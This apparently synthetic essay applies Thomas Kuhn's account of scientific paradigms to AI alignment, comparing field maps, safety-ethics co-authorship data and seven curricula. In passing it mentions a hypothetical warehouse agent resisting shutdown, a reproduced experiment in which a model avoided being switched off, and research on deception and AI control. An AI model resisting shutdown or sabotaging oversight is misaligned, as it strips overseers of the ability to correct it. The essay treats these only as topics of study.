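# How to Tell Whether a Science Has Formed a Paradigm, Applied to AI Alignment

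## What marks a mature scientific field

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including those more capable than their overseers, pursue what people intend or value. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to run a warehouse as cheaply as possible, and later wants to switch the agent off for repairs. The shutdown will cost money, so an agent that pursues only low cost has a reason to resist it. Alignment researchers want to know how to build an agent that allows the shutdown. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey for philosophers, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini call this work corrigibility and list it among the research directions of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also places the alignment of advanced systems within AI safety.

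People in the field often describe alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its schools still dispute the foundations, so work does not accumulate across them. On the online forum LessWrong, shminux (2023), in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, wrote that local alignment circles generally accepted the label for the whole field. The post gives one pseudonymous writer's impression of what insiders were saying in spring 2023, so it is weak evidence of how widely they accepted the label. The idea comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described how a science moves from quarrelling schools to steady, cumulative research and named some outward signs of the change.

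According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it is controversial whether any revolution in the strictly Kuhnian sense has ever happened. That dispute is mostly about how established sciences overturn their theories, so Kuhn's account of how a science starts can be judged separately.

### From competing schools to normal science

Kuhn observed that before Newton, students of light had no single accepted view of it. One group thought light was particles coming off bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still another thought the eye gave something off. Each writer felt he had to rebuild the subject from the ground up. He was fairly free to choose which observations to explain, and he argued with the other schools as much as he studied nature. Kuhn called these people scientists, but he thought the net result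 of their work was something less than science.

The history of electricity shows the change in more detail. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing as fundamental, explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction for as long as it could. Others thought attraction and repulsion equally basic but had just as much trouble with conduction. A third group began from conduction, pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors, and then struggled to explain attraction and repulsion. The idea of a fluid suggested trying to bottle it. In the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge, and Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the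 jar was the best argument for his theory. The theory won acceptance even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

After Franklin, electricians stopped restating first principles. They designed special equipment, studied a few selected effects far more closely than anyone had before, and wrote increasingly for one another. Kuhn dated the change to sometime between 1740 and 1780. Electricians still disagreed about some of the theory. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids instead of one, and the profession stayed divided for many years. But electricians soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both camps kept using Franklin's paradigm.

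Kuhn called an achievement like Franklin's a paradigm. It has to be unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. He also used the word more broadly, for all the shared commitments and model achievements from which a community learns which problems to work on and what counts as a solution. Kuhn called research within a paradigm normal science. Its researchers determine the facts the paradigm has shown to be revealing, improve the match between those facts and the paradigm's predictions, and develop the theory further. He compared a paradigm to a judicial decision in common law, which later courts apply and refine under new conditions.

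He added that a new paradigm's success is at first largely a promise, visible in a few incomplete examples. So a field can have a paradigm long before it has solved its main problem, and alignment could qualify before anyone has made a superhuman system safe. It would need a solved problem good enough to win over rival schools and show their members what to do next.

### The signs Kuhn named

Kuhn associated a group's first paradigm with specialised journals, specialists' societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum. He added that researchers write differently once they can take the foundations for granted. They leave explaining the foundations to textbook writers and start where the textbook stops. They publish brief articles that only colleagues can follow, instead of books for any interested reader like Franklin's and Darwin's. In such a field, writing a book is more likely to damage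 a scientist's reputation than to improve it.

At least one essay, written for a graduate seminar in the philosophy of science and posted on an online forum, has applied this passage to AI safety. It quoted Kuhn's sentence about journals, societies and curricula, and concluded that AI safety was pre-paradigmatic. Its list of things not yet established included peer-reviewed journals, regular conferences, university courses and professorships, and a firm definition of who counted as an AI safety scientist. The essay dates from around the end of 2022, since it cites a paper from that November and mentions a Stanford course for spring 2023. These facts change quickly, so the list is evidence only about 2022. A chapter arguing that AI safety is an emerging paradigm appeared later in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Gouveia (2025).

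The essay also leaves out the sentence's parenthesis, in which Kuhn exempted "fields like medicine, technology, and law", whose main reason for existing is an external social need. Such fields acquire journals and societies because society wants the service, whether or not their members share a paradigm. Alignment looks much like one of these fields. Its researchers want to understand AI systems, but most want to do so in order to prevent harm, and people outside the field want that harm prevented too. If alignment belongs with medicine, a new alignment journal is much weaker evidence of a paradigm than a new journal of electricity would have been in 1780.

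Kuhn wrote that these signs held only from about 150 years before his own time, when the institutions of scientific specialisation first took shape, until just before it, when the trappings of specialisation "acquired a prestige of their own". Once a journal confers prestige, people have a reason to found one before their field has a paradigm.

Alignment may also fit another of Kuhn's exceptions. He set aside fields such as biochemistry, which arose when mature specialties divided and recombined, because they did not go through the usual period of competing schools. Many alignment researchers trained in machine learning and kept its habits, so a well-established method in alignment could reflect the maturity of machine learning rather than of alignment.

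### What Kuhn changed in 1969

Readers complained that Kuhn's term "paradigm" was vague. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of it. In his 1969 Postscript, Kuhn reduced these to two and named each one.

Kuhn proposed the term "disciplinary matrix" for everything that the members of a discipline share, and he described four of its parts. The first three are symbolic generalisations, models and values. Symbolic generalisations are expressions that members use without dispute, such as f = ma or the law that elements combine in constant proportion by weight. Models are shared pictures of what the world consists of or resembles, such as the idea that heat is the motion of a body's parts or that gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls. Values are standards for judging work, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Researchers can share values but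 apply them differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory unacceptable, while Bohr expected ordinary research to remove it.

The remaining part is the exemplar, a concrete solved problem that students learn from and researchers imitate. Kuhn thought this the least understood idea in the book and the one that best deserved the name "paradigm". Physics students can recite f = ma long before they can use it. For a falling body the formula becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope it becomes hard to recognise. In Kuhn's view, students learn by working such problems to see a new situation as like an old one, and no set of rules replaces that ability.

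Researchers extend a science in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see the ball as a kind of pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then tackled a real pendulum, whose weight is spread out, by imagining it as many point pendulums tied together. If the ties broke in mid-swing, he reasoned, the pieces would fly up separately, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli treated water leaving a tank similarly. He worked out how far the water's centre of gravity falls in an instant, imagined each particle then rising on its own, and found the speed of the jet by setting the rise of their common centre of gravity equal to the fall. All three solutions rest on a single law, but a student who knew only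 its wording could have done very little with it.

In the Postscript, Kuhn also gave up his earlier view that a field matures when it first acquires a paradigm. He now said that the members of every scientific community, including the rival schools of the early period, already share the elements he had been calling a paradigm. When a field matures, its paradigm becomes one that "identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution", and assures a clever enough researcher of success.

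A test that asks only whether a paradigm is present can go wrong in two ways. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a research group working on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what an agent is), offers such a test. It defines the word as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. By this definition, any tight-knit school will pass if judged alone, since its members agree with one another. The electricians who believed electricity was a fluid would have passed in 1740. A productive field may also fail because its members still argue about something deep. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the laws of combining weights and built their work on them, while some denied that atoms existed, "sometimes vehemently" by Kuhn's account.

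A better test is what the shared commitments let people do. In a mature field, a researcher can take a problem that others recognise, use an earlier solution as a guide, and expect to finish, and colleagues from other schools can tell whether the result is right. This takes some agreement, because without it nobody can build on anyone else's answer, but two schools can agree enough to do this and still disagree about what intelligence is.

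### Intellectual and institutional signs

The signs of a mature field that Kuhn and later writers describe are intellectual or institutional. The intellectual signs are exemplars, agreed open problems, and methods that different groups use in the same way. The institutional signs are in the organisation around the research, such as journals, courses, societies and conferences. Textbooks can be both, since a university's adoption of a textbook is an institutional sign, but the book is an intellectual sign only if it contains solved problems that people copy.

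Institutional signs are appealing mostly because they are easier to count, but they can be related to maturity in several ways.

Institutions can follow a field's maturity, as in Kuhn's example of electricians, who first had foundations they could take for granted and then wrote articles for other electricians. Institutions can also help bring maturity about. On Kuhn's account, members of a field seldom disagree over fundamentals because they learned from the same concrete examples of research, and a course can teach everyone the same ones. Starting an alignment course while the schools are still arguing may therefore end the argument sooner. But a course can spread weak examples as easily as strong ones, and its graduates will then agree without being able to solve much.

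Institutions can also appear in an immature field because they carry prestige, meet a public need, or have a donor to pay for them. This makes them weaker evidence of maturity. Suppose that nine in ten mature fields have their own journal and only three in ten immature ones do. Finding a journal then multiplies the odds that a field is mature by three (0.9 divided by 0.3). If prestige and outside money later raise the share of immature fields with journals to eight in ten, the multiplier falls to about 1.1, and a journal is almost no evidence of maturity. These numbers are invented, but any institution becomes weaker evidence of maturity as it becomes more common in immature fields.

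A field can also be mature without the usual institutions. Ian Hacking, introducing the 2012 edition of Kuhn's book, pointed out that Kuhn had taken physical science as his model and that electronic archives had since become the main place to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that machine learning researchers have largely left journals for preprint servers, which post papers without waiting for peer review, and that AI safety moves too fast for journals to keep up. The lack of a leading alignment journal in 2026 would therefore be little evidence by itself that the field is immature. It is more useful to ask whether alignment researchers write short technical papers that assume a shared background, wherever they post them.

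### The order of work

A judge who wants to apply these signs to alignment can proceed in four steps.

1. Delimit the field. Kuhn insisted that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners and only through them a subject, so the group has to come first. He expected the smallest communities to have perhaps a hundred members. The forum essay put the number of people working directly on AI safety at about 400, which is room enough for several communities with different answers.
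2. Inspect each sign at two dates, here 2022 and 2026. One date shows only whether a journal or an exemplar exists. Two show whether researchers have begun to rely on it.
3. Correct for distortions. Philanthropic money can buy institutions before the research is ready for them, and unpublished work inside the companies that train the most capable models can hide solved problems from everyone else.
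4. Combine the signs by weight, since a simple count would let five cheap institutions outvote one missing exemplar. After 1969 the heaviest weight belongs to evidence that researchers solve puzzles which other schools recognise, and an institution adds to the case mainly where it has helped them do so.

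## Deciding which research counts as alignment

Whether alignment has its own journals or shared methods depends on which researchers are counted as working on it. Even the number of papers per year depends on this choice, as Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They first listed alignment papers on the preprint server arXiv using existing bibliographies, and the number of papers on that list fell sharply after 2019. They suspected that the list was missing papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers from their titles and abstracts and ran it over arXiv's main AI section. Once they added the papers it identified, output on arXiv had grown as fast as on the Alignment Forum, where much of the field posts its work.

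The program also made mistakes. Given one paper from the original list and one that a listed paper cited, it would rank the listed paper higher only about three times in four. Alignment papers use much the same words as papers in neighbouring areas, so somebody has to decide where the field ends.

### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for what scientists do and say to set their work apart from other activities. Philosophers had long looked for a property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn instead studied how scientists themselves drew the line, and found that they drew it differently for different audiences. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, arguing against the clergy, praised science as practical and based on observable facts. Against engineers, who could claim credit for practical inventions, he praised it as theoretical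 and worth pursuing for its own sake.

One of the three purposes Gieryn identified for boundary work is expansion, where a group claims authority over a domain that others hold, as Tyndall did with the clergy. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey that counts robustness and ethical behaviour among the objectives of alignment, is a mild case in AI. It covers methods for keeping a model accurate when its data changes, which machine learning researchers had studied for years without calling them alignment.

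Another purpose is monopoly, where a group keeps rivals out by denying that they belong. Gieryn's example was early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where established scholars shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability, transparency and present social harms of AI, is partly of this kind. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint on each side. Critics of safety research say that worrying about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research say that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) adds that the quarrel can involve dismissing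 ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" or accusing the founders of AI safety of malign intent.

The third purpose is to protect a group's autonomy. In the early 1980s the American government wanted to restrict scientific publishing for fear of helping the Soviet Union, and leading scientists answered that open university research was not the source of the damage. In AI, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, some researchers deflect hard questions about values with calls to focus on the technical work. This lets them avoid divisive arguments and can keep political fights from affecting their funding. Journals also do boundary work when they write scope rules, as the Alignment Journal has.

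A definition of alignment can serve its author's interests and still be good, but anyone who uses it to judge the field should know why the author wrote it.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

If AI ethics and AI safety were one community, AI ethics textbooks and conferences would count towards alignment's maturity. One way to test whether they are one community is to look at who writes papers with whom, usually by measuring homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group.

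Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho work on safety, and each has written a paper with the other two, making three links. Xu, Yan and Zoe work on ethics. Xu has written with Yan, and Yan with Zoe, which adds two links. Cho has also written with Xu. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83%. Of the four links that involve a safety researcher, three are internal (75%). Of the three that involve an ethics researcher, two are (67%). Both figures are lower than the overall one because the link between Cho and Xu is included in each group's figure but counted only once in the total.

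If these six people kept the same number of co-authors but chose them without regard to field, about half the links would still fall inside a group, so chance would produce a good part of the 83%.

Homophily depends on how the analyst classifies Mia, who works on both subjects and has written with Ben and with Yan. If she counts as a group of her own, homophily drops to 5/8, or 63%. If the analyst assigns her to safety, her link with Ben becomes internal and homophily is 6/8, or 75%. If the analyst leaves her out, it stays at 83%.

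Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept 11,831. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 6,442 that it classified as mainly about AI safety or AI ethics.

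Each paper was also labelled by the keywords it matched: pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5% of the total). Authors were labelled in the same way from all their papers, and only the 4,564 with at least two papers were kept.

Homophily was 83.1% among authors and 71.2% in a second network, where two papers are linked if they share an author. Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that a few people were on most of them. They write in the abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the bridging connections, but their method and results describe authors, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of these chains.

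They conclude that the divide between safety and ethics is built into the research community's structure. For several reasons, the divide is probably milder than the headline figures suggest.

The largest problem is the mixed authors, who are 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%). The published homophily figures don't count them as a separate group. Homophily was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so for each link between the two groups there were about 2.77 links within safety and 2.15 within ethics. That makes 4.92 of every 5.92 links internal, or 83.1%, the same as the overall figure. Links to a separate mixed group would have lowered the overall figure, so the calculation must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side, as with Mia. If it left them out, the 83.1% describes less than half of the authors in the network.

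The mixed label is unreliable too, and its errors make the divide look smaller. A safety paper whose abstract mentions "transparency" matches an ethics keyword and can be labeled mixed. If every paper had the average 9.5% chance of being mixed, an author of five safety papers would have a 39% chance of being labeled a mixed author without having worked on ethics. So the true share of people who do both is probably below 51%, but these data don't show how far below.

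The bridging result is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller repeated the calculation after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random. The top 5% of authors then lay on 86.4% of the chains, compared with 88.1% with the real labels. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people in AI having very many co-authors, and it would appear even if there were no divide between safety and ethics.

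Their figures on distance also show less separation than one would expect. Among pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five links. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers, probably because their community is loosely connected.

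Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints for sensible reasons, such as the lack of peer review and the risk of counting a paper twice. But the choice affects the two fields differently. Ethics has two large conferences of its own, which supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Kirchner and colleagues found three times as many alignment articles on the Alignment Forum as on their original arXiv list. A study of conference papers therefore covers most of AI ethics, but only the part of alignment that looks enough like ordinary machine learning to be accepted at conferences.

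Some split remains after all this, since even with two groups and no mixed authors, chance would put homophily near 51%, well below 83%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found a split in what the papers discuss. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. They also scored 272 of the papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is weaker evidence for the model's scores than it looks. The 95.4% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a paper on the circuits inside a language model has little reason to discuss hiring, and most papers in any specialty don't discuss neighboring ones.

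Of the 59 papers that did bridge the fields, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attack. These results mostly justify leaving AI ethics out, but alignment would then lose research on whose values AI should pursue. That question is part of alignment by definition, so research on it should count whichever conference it appears at.

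### A wide field or a narrow one

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) had earlier argued for a much wider boundary around safety itself. In November 2023, they searched two databases of academic publications for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following references from eleven influential works. They then discarded papers with no clear safety motive and papers that applied to only one narrow use, which left 383 papers.

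They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as training images with wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers corrigibility, agents that rewrite their own code, and the risk of extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gave three reasons for defining the field this broadly. Tying AI safety to extinction can exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, can mislead the public into thinking that safety research is only about extinction, and may lead people who doubt the extinction risk to oppose safety measures altogether. They also saw AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, and hoped that a broader definition would bring in more funding and support.

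The case for a narrower field is that advanced AI, such as the warehouse agent, might resist repair, while most other machines, such as aeroplanes, do not. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces AI existential safety, the prevention of AI risks on the scale of human extinction, back to Alan Turing and to I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion". Giving the warehouse agent a value for allowing shutdown does not solve the problem of resistance. If the value is too low, the agent still resists. If it is too high, the agent tries to get itself shut down. If the agent is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks, because it can always force a shutdown when they go badly. Building a better photo classifier does not help solve these problems.

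The evidence in *AI Safety for Everyone* cannot settle the matter, because the search method determined much of the result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that they had left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where some communities have most of their discussions about AI safety. Including every paper on "robust" learning while omitting these forums makes extinction a small topic in the results. Their later collection added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and the number of safety papers rose from 383 to 1,780. Some of that growth came from covering twenty more months, and some came from the broader search.

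How broadly alignment is defined strongly affects whether it seems to have a paradigm. A broad definition would include safe reinforcement learning (training agents by reward without letting them do damage during training), which borrows its mathematics from control theory, and robust classification, which has standard tests. The field would then look fairly mature because of methods that other disciplines had already developed. Under a narrow definition, it would be judged only on its own results.

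To decide which research counts as alignment, one can start with the field's definition and include work that fits it, if the work is intended to help with systems that people cannot fully check. This includes research on how to supervise a model whose answers are too difficult for its supervisors to evaluate, but not research on mislabelled photographs.

The definition alone would exclude AI control, which is research on getting useful work out of an AI system while assuming that the system may be trying to sabotage it. Control does not make the system pursue what people want. But alignment researchers do much of this work and discuss it with one another. In his 1969 Postscript, Kuhn suggested finding scientific communities through the conferences people attend, the drafts they circulate and the links among their citations. By that test control belongs with alignment, and the group should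 take priority over the definition, because a paradigm is something a group shares. Each later test is also worth repeating with the wide boundary. If a sign of maturity appears only when robust classification is included, it is not evidence that alignment itself has matured.

### What was inside the boundary in 2022 and in 2025

Kirchner and colleagues made the best map of the field as it stood in 2022. They took Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers, turned each title and abstract into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and let an algorithm sort the results into five clusters. They chose the names afterwards, by looking at who wrote most in each cluster:

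- Alignment foundations (988 articles) tries to put basic concepts such as agency on a formal footing.
- Value alignment (670) asks how to learn human preferences and keep AI systems from acting against them.
- Tool alignment (593) deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- Agent alignment (567) deals with systems that act in an environment, mostly trained by reinforcement learning.
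- AI governance (383) deals with politics, economics and institutions.

They warned that the choice of five clusters was partly a matter of taste, and that articles in the same cluster may still use different methods. They knew of the claim that alignment was pre-paradigmatic, but thought the open exploration might be a strength.

The foundations cluster was the largest, but it depended on very few people. Its five most prolific writers had 444 authorship credits on its 988 articles, compared with 75 credits on 593 articles for the top five in tool alignment. Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so anyone who ignored forum posts in 2022 would have missed most of the foundations cluster.

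*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the third in a yearly series of catalogues by Arb Research. It covers technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. The compilers went through the year's alignment papers on arXiv and all Alignment Forum posts, spent about two hours on each line of work, and listed some of its outputs. The review lists 772 outputs, not counting those grouped by company.

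The two maps use different categories, so any match between them is a judgement call. The table shows one reasonable match.

| Cluster in 2022 | Share of articles, 2022 | Nearest entries in the 2025 review | Share of outputs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 31% | Agent foundations, corrigibility and other theory | 8% |
| Value alignment | 21% | Model values, written constitutions, plural human values | 5% |
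| Tool alignment | 19% | Interpretability, evaluations, and the training, monitoring and control of language models | 76% |
| Agent alignment | 18% | Safe reinforcement learning, assistance games, mild optimisation | 3% |
| AI governance | 12% | Left out by the review's definition | – |
| No close match | – | Mostly work on many AI systems at once | 8% |

Most research in the field is now on language models. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) shows, in its examples of tool alignment, that in 2022 this research shared one cluster with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. By 2025 interpretability alone accounted for 202 of the 772 outputs, and evaluations, which test what models can do and whether they misbehave, accounted for 183.

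Some of the new lines of research could hardly have existed in 2022. Researchers now check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception (17 outputs) and study how training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in general (17 outputs). The 2022 distinction between tools and agents is also much less useful now that language models act as agents.

The fall in theory is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. Kirchner and colleagues counted every forum post, including short ones, while Arb Research listed selected outputs and admitted that its list mostly captures work "you can write a paper on already". Many of the old topics survive. In 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* described an agenda, pursued by about two people, based on "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds will settle on the same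 concepts. The 2025 review lists ten outputs on that subject.

The review's smallest counts are not very reliable. A reader from AE Studio pointed out that the three outputs listed under the company's approach had the right links but made-up titles. The review also cannot show whether governance research shrank, because its compilers chose to leave policy out.

Mainstream machine learning has absorbed at least one line of alignment research. In 2022 Kirchner and colleagues cited a paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback as an example of alignment research. By 2025 Arb Research described this kind of training as the job of post-training teams, which adjust a model after its main training, at most laboratories, and said that most of the industry was paying for it. Safe reinforcement learning may also have been absorbed. It has few entries in the 2025 review,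 but it is one of four main topics in the peer-reviewed papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected, so researchers still study it outside alignment.

If a method stops counting as alignment once companies adopt it, the research still called alignment will always look unsettled, however many problems the field has solved. Human feedback training should therefore count as an achievement of alignment research, even if the people who now use it call themselves machine learning engineers.

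The newest maps of the field cover little of 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published theirs that year, but it includes papers only up to July 2025. They confirm that reading a model's written reasoning and most work on models' inner mechanisms were still almost entirely safety topics, which ethics researchers had not taken up.

The organisation of the work also changed. The 2022 overview was largely a list of teams, each with its own plan. One team, for example, had four to six people studying how a system picks up values during training. By 2025 some lines of work included people from more than one company. Among the people Arb Research names under the monitoring of written reasoning, it lists some as safety researchers at OpenAI and others at Google DeepMind.

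## Textbooks and courses

Kuhn's doubts about textbooks began when he taught an experimental college course on physical science for non-scientists. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he recalled that he had almost finished a doctorate in theoretical physics at the time, and that the out-of-date theories he encountered through the course surprised him by undermining some of his own ideas about science. He concluded that textbooks give a misleading picture of how science develops because they are written to teach and persuade. He compared that picture to the idea of a nation's culture that a reader gets from a tourist brochure.

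Wang's *A Research on Kuhn's Theory of Science Textbooks* explains that Kuhn thought a scientific community needs textbooks to train its next generation and has to rewrite some or all of them after a revolution. The rewritten books hide the revolution because they teach students the winning theory without the dispute that came before it. This is part of why Kuhn called revolutions "nearly invisible" to scientists and the public. Textbooks also give all students the same worked problems, such as the falling body and the pendulum. Patton's *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* treats this training as a key part of Kuhn's explanation of why people trained in different paradigms have trouble understanding each other.

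A textbook that omits a dispute can be evidence that the dispute has ended, because an author can safely leave it out only when readers no longer argue about it. But the existence of a textbook alone proves little, because each of the rival schools of electricians could have written its own.

A stricter test is whether authors from different schools of thought cover the same core, whether teachers across the field would accept the same answers to their exercises, and whether the material still holds several years later.

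### Seven curricula compared

Alignment now has two general textbooks, both of which present themselves as books on AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. The centre put it online in 2024 and CRC Press printed it in 2025. It has eight chapters and 54 numbered sections, and one of those sections is called "Alignment". Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, wrote nine chapters for the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Four of them cover problems that most alignment researchers would recognise as their own:

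- specification: how to tell a system what people want
- generalisation: why a system may learn a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded
- scalable oversight: how to supervise work that is too hard for people to check
- interpretability

The courses vary more. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group run by a student society. ARENA, a five-week programme in London, trains people in the engineering side of the research. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is a graduate course taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Stanford's CS120 (2025) assigns mostly research papers.

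The table marks a topic "yes" if a published outline or description of the book or course mentions it. BlueDot's entry for deception comes from *Technical AI Safety* (2025), a participant's account of the course.

| Topic | Hendrycks | Atlas | BlueDot | MIT | ARENA | Harvard | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
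| Training from human feedback | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception or scheming | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Governance | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| AI control | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Scalable oversight | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Safety engineering | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Formal methods | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
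| Agent foundations | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means the outline doesn't mention the topic, though a teacher may still cover it. Some "yes" entries reflect little coverage. At Harvard, for example, evaluations appear as a student experiment but have no lecture of their own. In *AI Safety Atlas*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the Atlas team complains that Hendrycks squeezes evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into one subsection. The team had an interest in making its competitor's coverage look thin, and its similar complaint about alignment and robustness does not fit the online edition, which gives each its own section.

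### What the overlap is made of

Only interpretability and evaluations appear in all seven courses. They were also the two largest categories in Arb Research's 2025 catalogue, so the courses agree mostly about where researchers are working. Agreement about results would be stronger evidence of a paradigm. Two mechanics textbooks will solve the pendulum the same way, but two alignment courses can each have a week on interpretability and teach different things.

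Four of the outlines give enough detail to compare the techniques they cover, and no technique appears in all four. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, appear in the Atlas, MIT and ARENA outlines. Attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features lead to its answer, appear in the MIT and ARENA outlines. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, appear in the ARENA and Harvard outlines.

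Agreement is closer on one conceptual distinction. MIT AI Alignment separates "outer" from "inner" alignment, and Grey and colleagues make nearly the same split under the names specification and generalisation. If a firm rewards the warehouse agent for low costs and the agent saves money by skipping safety checks, that is an outer failure, because the reward left safety out. If the cheapest weeks during training happened to be the ones with empty shelves, the agent may learn to empty shelves and keep doing so even when it loses the firm money, which is an inner failure.

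The Atlas and the MIT group probably did not arrive at this split independently. In an earlier plan for the Atlas on Manifund, the team proposed covering material from three 2023 lectures by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger at the training programme MATS. The team also says it studies the curricula of BlueDot and other programmes, and BlueDot's interpretability readings include writing by Segerie. Harvard's course shared a guest lecturer with each of Stanford, ARENA and Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course. The seven curricula are therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be.

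Courses in a mature science normally share a common source, and every mechanics course takes its core from Newton. But Newton's mechanics also won over people who had started with other theories, which the split between outer and inner alignment has yet to do. Neither Harvard nor Stanford organises its course around the split, and Hendrycks divides the technical problems into monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety.

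The last row of the table is surprising because the foundations cluster was the largest in Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 map. Corrigibility, the warehouse agent's shutdown problem, is also not named in any of the seven outlines. Newcomers in 2026 can complete most of these courses without studying the research on what an agent is.

### Methods and positions

Some of this teaching gives students a skill, and some gives them a list of risks and opinions. ARENA is the best example of the first kind. In *New ARENA material*, its founder, Callum McDougall, describes exercise sets he added in early 2026, each taking a day or two. In the set on linear probes, students reproduce a paper by Marks and Tegmark on how language models represent truth. They run true and false statements through a model, record its internal activity and look for a direction in that activity that separates true statements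 from false ones. They then try the same technique on deception, following work by the evaluation group Apollo Research. This is close to what Kuhn meant by learning from exemplars, since students learn to see detecting a lie as a problem like detecting a false statement.

The exercises come with automatic tests, so students and teachers agree on whether the code is right, but the tests don't show what the result means. Another set of exercises reproduces an experiment by Palisade Research in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off. Students have to work out whether the behaviour was misaligned or had an innocent explanation, such as the model being, in McDougall's words, "really dumb". This question is harder than whether the code is right, and it is the one alignment researchers most need to agree on. At the end of the 2026 programme, the 26 participants rated their ability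 to identify circuits, the groups of components inside a model that do a particular job, at 7.9 out of 10, up from 4.3, though these self-ratings measure confidence rather than skill.

Training from human feedback is the other method that students learn by doing, and ARENA's students implement it themselves. Nathan Lambert has written a book about it, which he mentioned in a mailing-list reply to Smith (2025), in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*. But the method is now part of mainstream machine learning too, so alignment shares its best textbook candidate with another field.

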